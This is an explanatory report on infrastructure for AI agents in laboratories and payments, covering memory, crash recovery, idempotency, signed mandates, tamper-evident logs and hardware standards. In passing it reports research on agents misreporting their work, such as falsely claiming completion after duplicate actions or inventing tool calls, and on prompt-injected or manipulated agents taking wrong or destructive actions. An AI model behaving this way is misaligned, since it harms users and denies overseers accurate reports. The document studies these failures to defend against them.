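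In all these designs, people specify when the harness or the model should save something, either by deciding it in advance or by describing it in a prompt. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to make those decisions. Their system, AgeMem, has three tools that add, update and delete entries in long-term memory, and three that retrieve entries, summarise parts of the context and filter out irrelevant messages. In the first of three training stages, the model received information in casual conversation and could store it. The harness then cleared the context and supplied distracting messages. Finally, the model had to answer a question that depended on the earlier information.

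The reward came at the end. For each question the model made several attempts, and an attempt with total reward r received the score

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of four attempts earned 1 and two earned 0, the successful ones would score about +1 and the others about −1. Every step in an attempt received the same score, so a successful attempt also reinforced any useless notes it contained. Over many attempts this should average out, and the total reward also included a penalty for redundant storage. When the pipetting speed changes, AgeMem's model can call the update tool with the entry's identifier. But the three stages do not in themselves require a stored fact to change, and their distracting messages are unrelated to the question, so practice at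 such updates depends on the training data.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* takes the large number of competing designs as a sign that none yet works decisively well. For a laboratory that may have to explain its October results, storing facts with their dates or keeping memory in a version-controlled file seems safer than overwriting old entries.

### Resuming a task after a crash

Because none of this is enough to restart a half-finished plate, engineers use durable execution, in which software records each step as it finishes so that another computer can continue. Temporal, which sells such software, says in *Durable AI* that its product handles interruptions including crashes, network timeouts and waits of several days for human approval.

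Temporal divides a program into a workflow, which decides what to do next, and activities, which affect or consult the outside world. According to AI Engineer's account of a workshop, the service stores a history of which activities it scheduled and what they returned. If the computer running the workflow becomes unavailable, another one runs the workflow's code again, using stored results instead of repeating the activities that produced them. This process is called replay. After a few moments, the new computer reaches the first step without a stored result and continues from there.

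Replay requires the code to make the same decisions the second time, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently. In *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, Pathak considers this a serious mismatch between agents and existing workflow software, and suggests running the agent's whole loop as a single activity that saves its own state after every tool call. Pydantic, whose agent framework works with Temporal, instead makes each model request and each tool call that uses the network a separate activity. Replay then reuses the model's recorded reply, which removes most of the problem. Using smaller activities also means less work is lost in a failure, because an activity that fails partway restarts from its beginning.

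A checkpoint saves the state itself, which can shorten replay. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three settings for when LangGraph saves checkpoints: only when a run ends or pauses, in the background while the next step runs, or before the next step starts. The first is fastest but can't recover a run that crashes partway through, and the second can lose the latest checkpoint in a crash. A laboratory agent should use the third, because a few milliseconds of delay matter less than a ruined plate. Even then, the pump can finish a movement before the harness has saved anything about it.

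### Fifty microlitres, twice

Suppose the agent orders 50 microlitres of reagent for well A1:

1. The harness records that the step has started.
2. It sends the command to the pump.
3. The pump dispenses 50 microlitres.
4. The harness crashes before it records the result.

After the restart, the log records a start but no result. The log would look the same if the harness had crashed just before sending the command. If the software sends the command again, the well ends up with 100 microlitres. A well in a standard 96-well plate holds more than 300, so the extra liquid doesn't overflow and reveal the error, and the later colour reading is wrong.

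A request identifier prevents this if the pump keeps a record of it. Before the first attempt, the harness creates an identifier, such as `plate7-A1-step12`, and saves it. The pump stores the identifier with the result and, if the same identifier arrives again, returns that result without moving. The harness can then repeat the request until it gets an answer, and the pump will carry it out only once. The pump should also reject a request that reuses an identifier with a different volume.

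The harness must save the identifier before it sends the command. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* warns that an identifier created outside a recorded step changes on replay, so the receiving service treats the retry as a new request. A payment database can save a charge and its identifier in a single transaction, but no transaction can include the movement of a pump's piston, so the pump should save the identifier before it moves. If it loses power halfway, it should report the outcome as unknown when it restarts.

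It is less obvious who should create the identifier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as a hash of the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. With ten-minute intervals, a command sent at 10:09 and repeated at 10:11 would get two identifiers and could run twice. If the procedure required two identical doses within one interval, they would share an identifier and the pump would skip the second dose.

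Leaving the identifier to the model is also risky. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a pilot with 17 interrupted tasks and one small model, gpt-oss-20b. The number of harmful recoveries did not detectably fall, because the model invented a new identifier when it repeated an operation. Recent larger models do better. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated episodes in which calls to services such as billing and email failed in different ways. When every action that needed an identifier could accept one, agents supplied it in 98% of the episodes with failures, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 requests with the original identifier while the first request was still on its way, and none of these produced a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent changed the identifier on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries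 produced a duplicate. The harness should therefore assign one identifier to each step of the plan and keep it through every attempt.

### When the device keeps no identifier

Many tools have no such feature, so the obvious alternative is for the agent to check whether an action has taken effect before repeating it. In Li's experiments, this worked well when the action was complete and only the reply had been lost. The six strongest models, which were instructed to do everything exactly once, created duplicates in 0.5% of those episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one took effect.

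Li proves that no method based only on checking can prevent a command and its replacement from both taking effect, unless there is a known limit on how late a command can arrive. A method that always finishes the job when the first command is lost must at some point send another. If the first command is merely late and arrives after that point, every check until then gives the same result as if it were lost. The method therefore sends another command in this case too, and both take effect.

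Waiting longer before checking helps, but slowly. Li tested this with four models and delays that ranged from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Tasks with every action done exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Services accept request identifiers | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

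A laboratory has an option that a customer of a remote service usually lacks, which is to stop the machine. For a pump that keeps no identifiers, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Before the step, weigh the plate, record the intention to dispense and turn off automatic retries.
2. After a crash, halt the pump and clear its queue, so that no late command can run.
3. Weigh the plate again. Fifty microlitres of a watery reagent weigh about 50 milligrams.
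4. If the result is clear, record it or send the command again. If not, mark the well as unusable and repeat the step in a fresh one, or ask a person if the sample is irreplaceable.

AWS offers a setting for the first step that makes the software confirm it has saved a record of the step's start before running it. If the step is interrupted and retries are off, the software reports an error instead of running the step again. The step therefore runs at most once, not exactly once as AWS's page states, because a crash after the record is saved but before the command is sent means the step never runs. The setting replaces the risk of a double dose with the risk of a missed one, which is usually easier to correct.

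Asking a person can be better than using an unreliable check. In Li's study, when an action had taken effect but the agent had no way to check it, the strongest models repeated it in 13% of episodes, compared with around 30% for non-idempotent actions they could check. Without a check, the agents usually asked the human operator. Li's simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real technician cannot reliably tell 50 microlitres from 100 by eye.

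Agents also need a way to detect uncertain outcomes. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Pathak recommends that the code around each tool sort errors into three groups: safe to retry, unsafe to retry and requiring a person. A timeout from a pump without identifiers requires a person, even though many programs retry timeouts automatically.

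### Undoing what cannot be rolled back

Sometimes a step fails and the earlier ones no longer make sense. An agent that has booked a robot, ordered reagent and dispensed part of it cannot undo those steps the way a database cancels an unfinished transaction. The saga pattern, which Pathak recommends for long tasks, gives each step a compensating action and runs these in reverse order after a failure. Here the agent would discard the affected wells, cancel the reagent order and release the robot. Some effects remain afterward, such as a cancellation fee or a used-up sample, so steps without a good compensating action should come as late as possible.

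Compensation also depends on knowing which steps took effect. If the agent removes 50 microlitres to correct a second dose that never happened, the volume will be wrong. Trofimov and Novikov examined how agents recovered in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, after code had failed partway through. They estimate that 24.6% of recoveries (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%) left the user's data or orders in a state the task did not allow. Of the 30 harmful cases behind that estimate, 20 repeated an action, four destroyed existing data (for example, by emptying a shopping cart), and six took a wrong new action. Request identifiers can prevent repeats, but they cannot stop an agent from taking a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product.

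The rate may be lower for current agents, since only nine of the 200 sampled episodes came from models released in 2026. Most of the confirmed failures involved a single shopping app.

### Memory as a shared service

Most agents have their own memory code, which works with one harness and one kind of storage. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM Research argue that memory should become middleware, a shared layer between agents and storage. They compare this to databases, which became largely interchangeable for programmers because they all accept the query language SQL. In one of their examples, a coding agent learns after a failure that one service's test settings should not be copied to production. If the lesson stays in one developer's agent, colleagues' agents can repeat the mistake, and the lesson is lost when the developer changes tools.

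Altk-evolve is a first version of a shared memory layer for agents. Agents can search, save, publish and delete memories through MCP. People merge and inspect memories through separate interfaces, so that changes to shared knowledge are visible. The same layer runs with four coding agents and three kinds of storage.

That shows the software is portable, but it is weaker evidence that the memories are. Jayaram and colleagues measured the benefit with a single GPT-4.1 agent, and they leave testing whether memories keep their effect in another agent to future work. Each of the four coding agents also needs its own connection because there is no common interface yet. Until a standard exists, an organisation that adopts a memory layer may come to depend on that layer's supplier instead of the agent's. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, claim that no major cloud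 platform for agents offers hosted memory as a managed service. Jayaram and colleagues cite such services from Amazon and Cloudflare, so the claim is wrong or at least out of date, though those services do lack a common standard.

Privacy becomes harder to protect as more agents share a memory. One user's note can reach another user's agent, and a planted memory can spread in the same way. Altk-evolve records where each memory came from and keeps it private unless someone publishes it. But it also merges similar lessons into general advice, so if three researchers contributed to one guideline and one asks for deletion, the software has to identify which part came from that person. Detailed rules for access by role and for how long to keep memories are still planned.

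Jayaram and colleagues also want organisations to publish policies and guardrails as shared memories. Such a memory can give a model a rule, but a search may not return the memory, and the model may not follow the rule. Software that checks every command should therefore also enforce a limit on how much reagent a robot can dispense.

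## How an agent's authority and actions are signed and recorded

Online payment systems are usually designed for a person who is there to press "buy". When an agent pays while its user is away, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the user agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates that the user approves in advance. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a particular pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 but will not be there to buy them.

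### Shoes for under 100 dollars

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the shoes and places the order. The user approves the mandates on the trusted surface, a screen run by software without a language model. The merchant sells the shoes, the credential provider (a digital wallet, for example) controls access to the user's card, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. AP2 assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved as a possible attacker and requires deterministic code to do the checking.

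Adapted from AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits without fixing a particular order. The checkout mandate allows one pair of the shoes, identified by product number, from a named merchant. The payment mandate allows up to $99.99 to that merchant from a named card. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The trusted surface shows the user both mandates. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, the surface signs them, and the user leaves.
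3. Days later the price falls to $94. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the shoes and the price.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this one order and signs them with its own secret key. One covers the merchant's checkout, and the other states the amount, the merchant and the card.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment token.
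6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks them and passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks the payment mandates and takes the $94. It signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt with an order number.

Hashes tie these documents together, with H(x) standing for the hash of x:

```text
open payment mandate     contains  H(open checkout mandate)
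closed checkout mandate  contains  H(signed checkout), H(open checkout mandate)
closed payment mandate   contains  H(signed checkout), H(open payment mandate)
checkout receipt         contains  H(closed checkout mandate)
payment receipt          contains  H(closed payment mandate)
```

Because both closed mandates contain the hash of the same checkout, nobody can attach the payment to a different basket without causing a mismatch. A thief who copies the open mandates cannot close them without the agent's secret key. Each company then checks the part it is responsible for:

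| Party | What it checks | Example of what it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The mandate matches its latest checkout, and the items and shop are on the user's list | An order for different shoes |
| Credential provider | The amount, payee and card are within the user's limits | A price of $120 |
| Payment processor | The token belongs to this checkout | A token from another purchase |

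A failed check produces a signed receipt with an error code. If a company's software does not recognise one of the limits, it must treat that limit as failed. The software can also ask for the user to return and approve the exact order.

The design also limits what each company learns. If the user had approved three shops, the open mandate would store each shop's details as a hash that includes a random value, and the agent would reveal only the shop that got the order. The price limit is in the payment mandate, which normally does not go to the merchant, but a shop that processes its own payments could see that the user was willing to pay $99.99.

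The documentation is inconsistent about how to write that limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $99.99 is written as 9999, but a short example in the same document uses 100.50. If one company's software reads the field in cents and another's reads it in dollars, a limit of 9999 allows a payment of up to $99.99 in the first and $9,999 in the second.

### What the mandates leave to trust

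In step 2, AP2 lets the user sign the mandates with a key linked to a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank, or lets the agent's provider sign them with its own key after the user approves. The provider's signature shows only that the provider says the user agreed, which is weak evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider. AP2 also lets one company play several or even all five roles, in which case AP2's separate checks are no longer independent.

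To prevent duplicate purchases, an agent that has presented a mandate must not use it for another order until it receives a signed rejection. If the reply is lost, the user may end up without the item but should not end up with two. The credential provider may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require it to, so this protection depends largely on the deterministic code that guards the agent's key.

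Limits also cover only what someone thought to include. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on the shops and items in an order, but not on the delivery address. Unless the merchant or the surrounding shopping protocol fixes the address, a manipulated agent could send the shoes to the wrong house with every signature valid, though the user would still lose no more than $99.99.

The length of a mandate is also a trade-off. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the mandates in its published example last one hour. A user waiting for a sale may need a mandate that lasts a month, but a compromised agent could also use it during that time.

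AP2 v0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the user's agent delegates the shoe purchase to a specialist agent, the specialist cannot close the open mandates because they name the first agent's key. The first agent could share its secret key, but then nobody could tell which of the two had signed. The specification also does not cover how companies should handle disputes, how long they must keep the evidence or how an investigator obtains it. It does describe how to verify the documents once someone has collected them.

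Everything above describes a design. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies, so they show that the messages fit together but not how often real purchases go wrong. The design could be useful outside shopping, since AP2 lets developers define new kinds of mandates and limits. A laboratory could write a mandate that allows an agent to dispense at most 20 millilitres today, provided that the robot's controller can check it.

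### What Verifiable Intent adds

A bank asked to approve the $94 charge may want evidence of the user's consent that does not depend on a particular shopping protocol. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide such evidence. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, says AP2 coordinates authorisation and Verifiable Intent proves it.

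Verifiable Intent uses three signed layers. In the first, which lasts about a year, a credential provider vouches for a key on the user's device. The user's key signs the second layer, which contains either a final purchase or a set of limits and the agent's key. If it sets limits, the agent signs the third layer when it buys something. A bank can trace these signatures back to the user's device without trusting the company that supplied the agent.

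AP2's option of signing with a user credential offers much the same protection, so the format mainly adds portability. Mastercard intends it to work with other agent protocols, wallets and even other payment networks. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* calls the result a tamper-proof log, which is too strong because signatures reveal changes but don't prevent them, and the log doesn't record purchases the agent makes through other channels.

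### Hash chains and their blind spots

Mandates suit a few consequential actions. For the thousands of smaller ones in a week of laboratory work, an operator normally relies on a log, and can link its entries in a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. Suppose a log from the protein assay has four entries:

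| i | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The biologist approves up to 20 millilitres of reagent |
| 2 | The pump dispenses 50 microlitres into well A1 |
| 3 | The pump dispenses 50 microlitres into well A2 |
| 4 | The plate reader measures both wells |

If someone changes 50 to 25 in entry 2, recalculating h_2 no longer gives the stored value. Replacing h_2 creates a mismatch at h_3, and so on to the end. An editor who recalculates all three hashes ends up with a different h_4, and a partner laboratory that received the original h_4 by email can detect the difference.

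Three other problems leave the chain intact, and each needs a different witness:

- Someone deletes entry 4. The first three entries still form a valid chain, so an outsider must hold a copy of h_4 or at least know that a fourth entry existed.
- The pump moves, but the harness never writes an entry. Only a separate record of the pump's movements, such as its controller's log, can reveal the omission.
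- The harness records 50 microlitres when the pump dispensed 25. The chain preserves the false number, and somebody has to measure the liquid to find out.

Harness logs can be misleading even when nobody tampers with them, and a hash chain doesn't prevent this because it only detects changes made after a record is written. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by coding-agent harnesses and judged 33 of them misleading. All but two of the 33 came from one harness, SWE-agent. Some of its records omitted tool calls that the model had made in parallel, and others attributed the harness's own text to the model.

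In a further test, *Hearsay* planted a program that reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and to the log. A witness built from the operating system's record of activity detected the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. The test was small and used only one harness, but it shows why the witness should get its information by a separate route.

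A harness can block actions that it cannot record. *CATP*, the design for signed authorisation receipts, requires the software to save its evidence before it releases an approved action, and to block the action if the save fails. This removes one cause of missing entries, provided that every action goes through that software.

### Who should sign the receipt

The agent's runtime, the service it calls and an outside ledger can each contribute to a record of the agent's actions. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the runtime authenticate a receipt for every tool call. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the service that received the call authenticate the receipt instead. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave the recording to the operator but publish hashes of the log on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many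 computers.

| Design | Measured cost | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|
| Basu: runtime | About 12 milliseconds per answer | 91% of planted false statements, with 4% false alarms |
| Figuera: receiving service | 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify it; 467 bytes | Not tested |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: outside ledger | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events | All planted edits, deletions, reorderings and forks |

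The detection figures are not comparable because the designs detect different things. Basu's receipts are used to detect when a model misreports its work. If a search returns three emails and the model reports five, software compares the answer with the receipt and flags the mismatch. The runtime authenticates each receipt with a keyed hash, using a key the model cannot access. But anyone who can check a keyed hash can also make one, so an operator could forge receipts without an outsider being able to tell.

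The 91% figure also calls for some caution. Basu tested 1,800 constructed answers, 1,200 of which contained one of six types of false statement. Detection ranged from 94% for invented tool calls to 78% for invented sources. The six types were equally common, but their detection rates average 87%, not 91%. Real models may also make subtler mistakes than the planted ones.

Figuera's protocol, Sello, addresses dishonest operators. The agent's access token contains its owner's public encryption key. After the agent calls a service, the service records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts this receipt with the owner's key, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log, an append-only list that outside witnesses also sign. The owner later finds the receipts by the token's hash. A compromised agent cannot forge them because it does not have any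 service's secret key.

The overhead is low, though Figuera measured it on one laptop with a simulated log and no network delay. Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. The log's operator could also leave out valid receipts, although an owner can detect this by downloading the whole log. The most important limitation is that services have to choose to take part, and Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026.

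Bindschaedler and colleagues start with a hash chain and group every 100 events into a Merkle tree. This structure hashes events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root M is left. To show that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the operator supplies only seven other hashes. Each batch also links to the one before it:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

The system publishes only R_t, a 32-byte value, so the ledger reveals nothing about the events themselves. At one event per second, a batch closes every 100 seconds. An attacker who takes over the computer can rewrite only the events since the last published value without creating a mismatch with the ledger.

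In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, and missed the final event both times because nothing came after it. The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of positions, since the chain would miss only one in 10,000 edits at random positions. However, an attacker can choose to target the last event. Adding Merkle batches also caught changes to the final event, assuming the attacker could not also rewrite the batch hashes.

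In a fork, an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different person. Both versions are internally consistent, so neither the chain nor the batches detected any of the ten forks. Publishing the batch values on the ledger exposed all ten, because only one version could match it.

The 48 microseconds in the table is the total time to record an event. Plain logging took 20, so the protection adds less than 30. The $2.30 assumes a secondary network with low fees; the same work would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Neither figure is an obstacle for a pump that moves a few times a minute, but the second would rule out frequent publication for a busy agent.

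An operator could combine these designs by publishing hashes of its own detailed log and collecting receipts from the services that matter most. An investigator would then have the agent's log, hashes that fix when it was written, and the services' own account of their dealings with the agent.

### The effect behind the signature

In the shoe purchase, every document can pass every check even if the user receives an empty box. The merchant's receipt shows that the merchant accepted an order, and the processor's receipt shows that the processor reported a successful payment, but neither receipt shows what went into the parcel. The delivery company's record would help establish what the user received, though a photograph of the open box would be stronger evidence.

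Similarly, a valid mandate is good evidence that the trusted surface displayed certain terms and that someone confirmed them, but it does not show whether the user noticed that the product number referred to a size 9. Zhao likewise lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be determined even when every record exists.

Basu's results give a rough indication of how this works in practice. Of the answers that the system marked "fully verified", 98.7% were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data, which the receipt recorded accurately. Wrong data was rare on that benchmark, but the rate depends on the tools. A pipette in a foaming reagent could return wrong data much more often than an email search.

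It therefore helps to decide what would settle a question before looking at the signatures. Zhao's method first fixes the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, to check the claim "my agent bought only what I authorised in November", the user would take the signed mandates as the policy and the bank's card statement as an independent record of the purchases.

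The claim is false if the statement shows an agent purchase that no mandate covers and the set of mandates is complete. If every agent purchase on the statement matches a mandate, the claim holds for that card. If the statement doesn't distinguish the agent's purchases from the user's own, nobody can tell whether the claim is true. Missing records cause the same problem. In Zhao's hypothetical email case, the firm loses an hour of its approval log when it moves its storage, so an auditor can't tell whether an email from that hour was approved.

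### When an ordinary log is enough

Most people who read an agent's log want to find out why something broke. They share the operator's goal and need searchable details. Signing helps them little and adds keys to protect, replace and revoke. An unsigned log that includes a tool call's arguments and result is more useful to them than a signed one that records only the tool's name.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' own experiments support this view. In a simulated prompt injection, they looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of a structured log returned only the correct entry. The improvement came from giving each kind of information its own field, with no cryptography involved. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, even the plain log was enough to work out what had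 happened.

The plain log was not enough to convince a neutral party who trusted neither organisation. Figuera makes the same objection to current monitoring products, because the operator who may be at fault also controls the evidence. This is a good reason to keep records outside the operator's control when the operator and the reader may end up in a dispute, but a much weaker one when they work for the same laboratory.

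The amount spent on evidence should depend on who has to believe it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same auditor can use a transparency log or a timestamping service, which may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The researchers see a case for a blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. Our biologist needs a structured log with a copy that the agent cannot edit. A payment that involves a user, a shop and a bank justifies signed mandates, because each of them could lose money if another's record of the payment is wrong.

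### Standards and legal duties

Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. According to AP2's documentation, work on the specification continues in two FIDO groups, the Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group and the Payments Technical Working Group. Kaushik's main concern is that separate protocols would describe consent in incompatible ways. Moving both designs to one organisation should reduce that risk, but it does not oblige a shop or a bank to adopt either.

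The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but its guidance does not yet settle what an agent's records should contain. Zhao examined two NIST drafts current in September 2026. The draft on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves complete systems to future work. The harness determines much of what an agent can do, so documentation of the model alone cannot show which approval step was in force on a given day.

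The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has several drafts on agent authorisation. An IETF working group backs one called AIMS, which requires tamper-evident audit records and does not treat a confirmation in a user interface as an authorisation by itself. But its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action and not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet that minimum without showing where a confidential file went.

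Other proposals come from individuals and have no such backing. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and delegation through several agents. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another submission to the IETF, argues that no current specification explains how the existing pieces fit together. In *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), the agent proposes a rule that software can check, such as a transaction limit of 50, and an authorisation server decides whether to endorse it. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, so a company that builds on one of these may have to change its software later.

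Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but the Act does not specify what cryptography the logs should use. According to Zhao, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Figuera notes that Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs for six months. These duties do not cover every agent and may well not apply to a shopping assistant.

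Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not require a hash chain or a signature. An operator could therefore meet the logging duty with an ordinary database and still leave a court with only the operator's version of events.

### Keeping records when the cryptography weakens

AP2's examples use ES256 signatures, and Sello uses Ed25519. Both methods rely on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the secret key from the public one.

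In August 2024, NIST published three post-quantum standards designed to withstand such attacks. FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 cover signatures, and FIPS 203 covers setting up encryption keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set a 2035 target for completing the switch to post-quantum methods.

Records kept for years are more exposed than a payment that clears in seconds. If someone in 2031 can work out a secret key from its public key, they can sign a mandate and date it November 2026. The forgery would look the same as a genuine mandate from that month, so the user could plausibly deny having signed either.

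Evidence of a record's age can distinguish it from a later forgery. An organisation can hash its existing records now, have an independent party timestamp the result with a post-quantum signature, and repeat this whenever a method comes into doubt. A record forged in 2031 would have no timestamp from 2026. This works only if the hash function remains sound and the organisation acts before the old signatures become forgeable. The organisation also has to keep the original documents, because a hash cannot restore them.

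Encryption is harder to repair once the encrypted data is public. Sello places encrypted receipts in a public log, where anyone can copy them. If the encryption is later broken, those copies become readable, and changing the algorithm cannot protect them. The Flight Recorder puts only hashes on the public ledger and keeps the encrypted events elsewhere, so its operator can re-encrypt them with a newer method. This is a strong reason to publish only hashes and keep the receipts private when records must stay confidential for decades, such as those that identify patients.

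## How agents are connected to physical equipment

A robot's controller can check a mandate or return a receipt only after somebody has connected the robot to the agent. Anthropic estimates that a laboratory or factory typically needs weeks, if not months, to integrate its hardware.

### Why instruments are hard to connect

Laboratories buy instruments from different makers over many years. *UniLabOS* (2025), a paper on laboratory software, describes the resulting mix of connections, from old serial and GPIB cables to USB, Ethernet and proprietary protocols. Each new device often needs its own driver, software that translates general commands into that device's own commands. It also needs "glue code" to pass data to other devices, which may use incompatible file formats.

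According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the company noze, a team at Carnegie Mellon University had to connect three machines that were each controlled differently. The robotic arm came with a scheduler that monitored a folder for job files. Programs could control the liquid handler only through ActiveX/COM, an old Windows scripting method. The plate reader had no interface for programs, only on-screen menus.

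If every pair of n devices needs a custom link, a laboratory needs n(n − 1)/2 links, or 3 for three devices and 21 for seven. With a shared interface, it needs only n drivers. Few laboratories link every pair, so the real reduction is smaller, but people who build such systems know the problem. Buntz quotes Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, as saying that even a camera and a microscope stage needed a custom integration to work together.

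Some of what an agent needs to know isn't in any software. The weight of a robotic arm affects how to move it safely, but may appear only in a paper manual. The one technician who knows that a pump sticks on cold mornings may never have written that down.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it developed with Janelia, on 27 August 2026. The standard grew out of Bast's practice of keeping the state of a whole microscope rig in one area of shared memory, where any program could look up a setting by name.

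Each device gets an MHS driver. For the biologist's heating block, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The driver translates two general commands, read and write, into the block's own commands. Reading returns the current temperature, and writing changes the target.
2. The driver makes the block discoverable in a standard format, so that agents and other devices can find it on the network.
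3. Someone who knows the block adds tags, which are notes in ordinary language. One might state that the outer wells heat more slowly. An agent can also interview the user and write the tags from the answers.
4. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file, which lists what the block measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.
5. The agent reads the file and controls the block through MCP, a command line or code files, which are programs that call the drivers.

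The heater's MCP tool also had a description and a temperature range, but they applied only to calls through that MCP server. An MHS driver sits below all three routes, so a limit in the driver should apply to a script as well as to a typed call.

Anthropic has not explained how a note in ordinary language becomes an enforced limit. To enforce "keep enzymes below 40 °C", software needs a number, a unit and some way to determine that the block contains an enzyme. Zhu and Cai point out that a driver cannot determine the correct limits by itself or guarantee that the tags are complete. If the user forgets to mention a hazard, the reference file will probably omit it too.

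Treating every action as a read or a write also hides differences between actions, including whether a command is safe to repeat. Zhu and Cai want drivers to declare which commands are idempotent and to give the age and uncertainty of each sensor value. Without the age, an agent could read 37 °C from shared memory an hour after the sensor failed and mistake it for a current reading.

MHS is not tied to Anthropic's models. Jonah Cool, who leads the company's science partnerships, says in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) that Anthropic wants to keep scientists from being locked in to one vendor. MHS does need a programming interface, which some equipment lacks, and Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one. The Carnegie Mellon team worked around the lack of an interface by having its driver operate the plate reader's screen, but such a driver may stop working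 when the manufacturer moves a button.

Public information about MHS so far consists of Anthropic's announcement and accounts from companies and laboratories that tried it. On 29 August, noze found no published specification, licence, conformance tests, written security model or official code repository. Some developers had already started GitHub projects in anticipation of the specification. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview, but apparently had not done so by early December 2026. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether a driver described as following MHS enforces its limits, or whether the licence prevents the lock-in that Cool wants to avoid.

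### SiLA 2, OPC UA and robot software

Laboratories have had a standard for integrating devices, SiLA 2, since 2018, so Anthropic exaggerated when it said in its announcement that there was previously no standardised way to do this. Under SiLA 2, a manufacturer describes an instrument's commands and data, including the type of each value, in a machine-readable language. The instrument announces itself on the local network, and other programs can then call its commands or subscribe to a stream of measurements. noze found maintained versions in several programming languages, including one updated on the day of the MHS preview.

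Factories use OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between machines and control systems. LADS, an extension for laboratory and analytical devices, followed in January 2024. It includes information such as whether a device is calibrated, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai.

*LAP* (2026) argues that such standards do not suit AI agents because they assume a client that knows in advance exactly which commands to send. It lists several things that SiLA 2 lacks, including safety limits for each capability, a way to reserve an instrument and a way to match a request in ordinary language to what the instrument can currently do. *LAP* proposes a competing protocol, so it may overstate what SiLA 2 lacks. But its point about the client is fair. A programmer who connects a centrifuge can read the manual and write the commands into the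 code beforehand, whereas an agent may encounter the centrifuge for the first time in the middle of a task.

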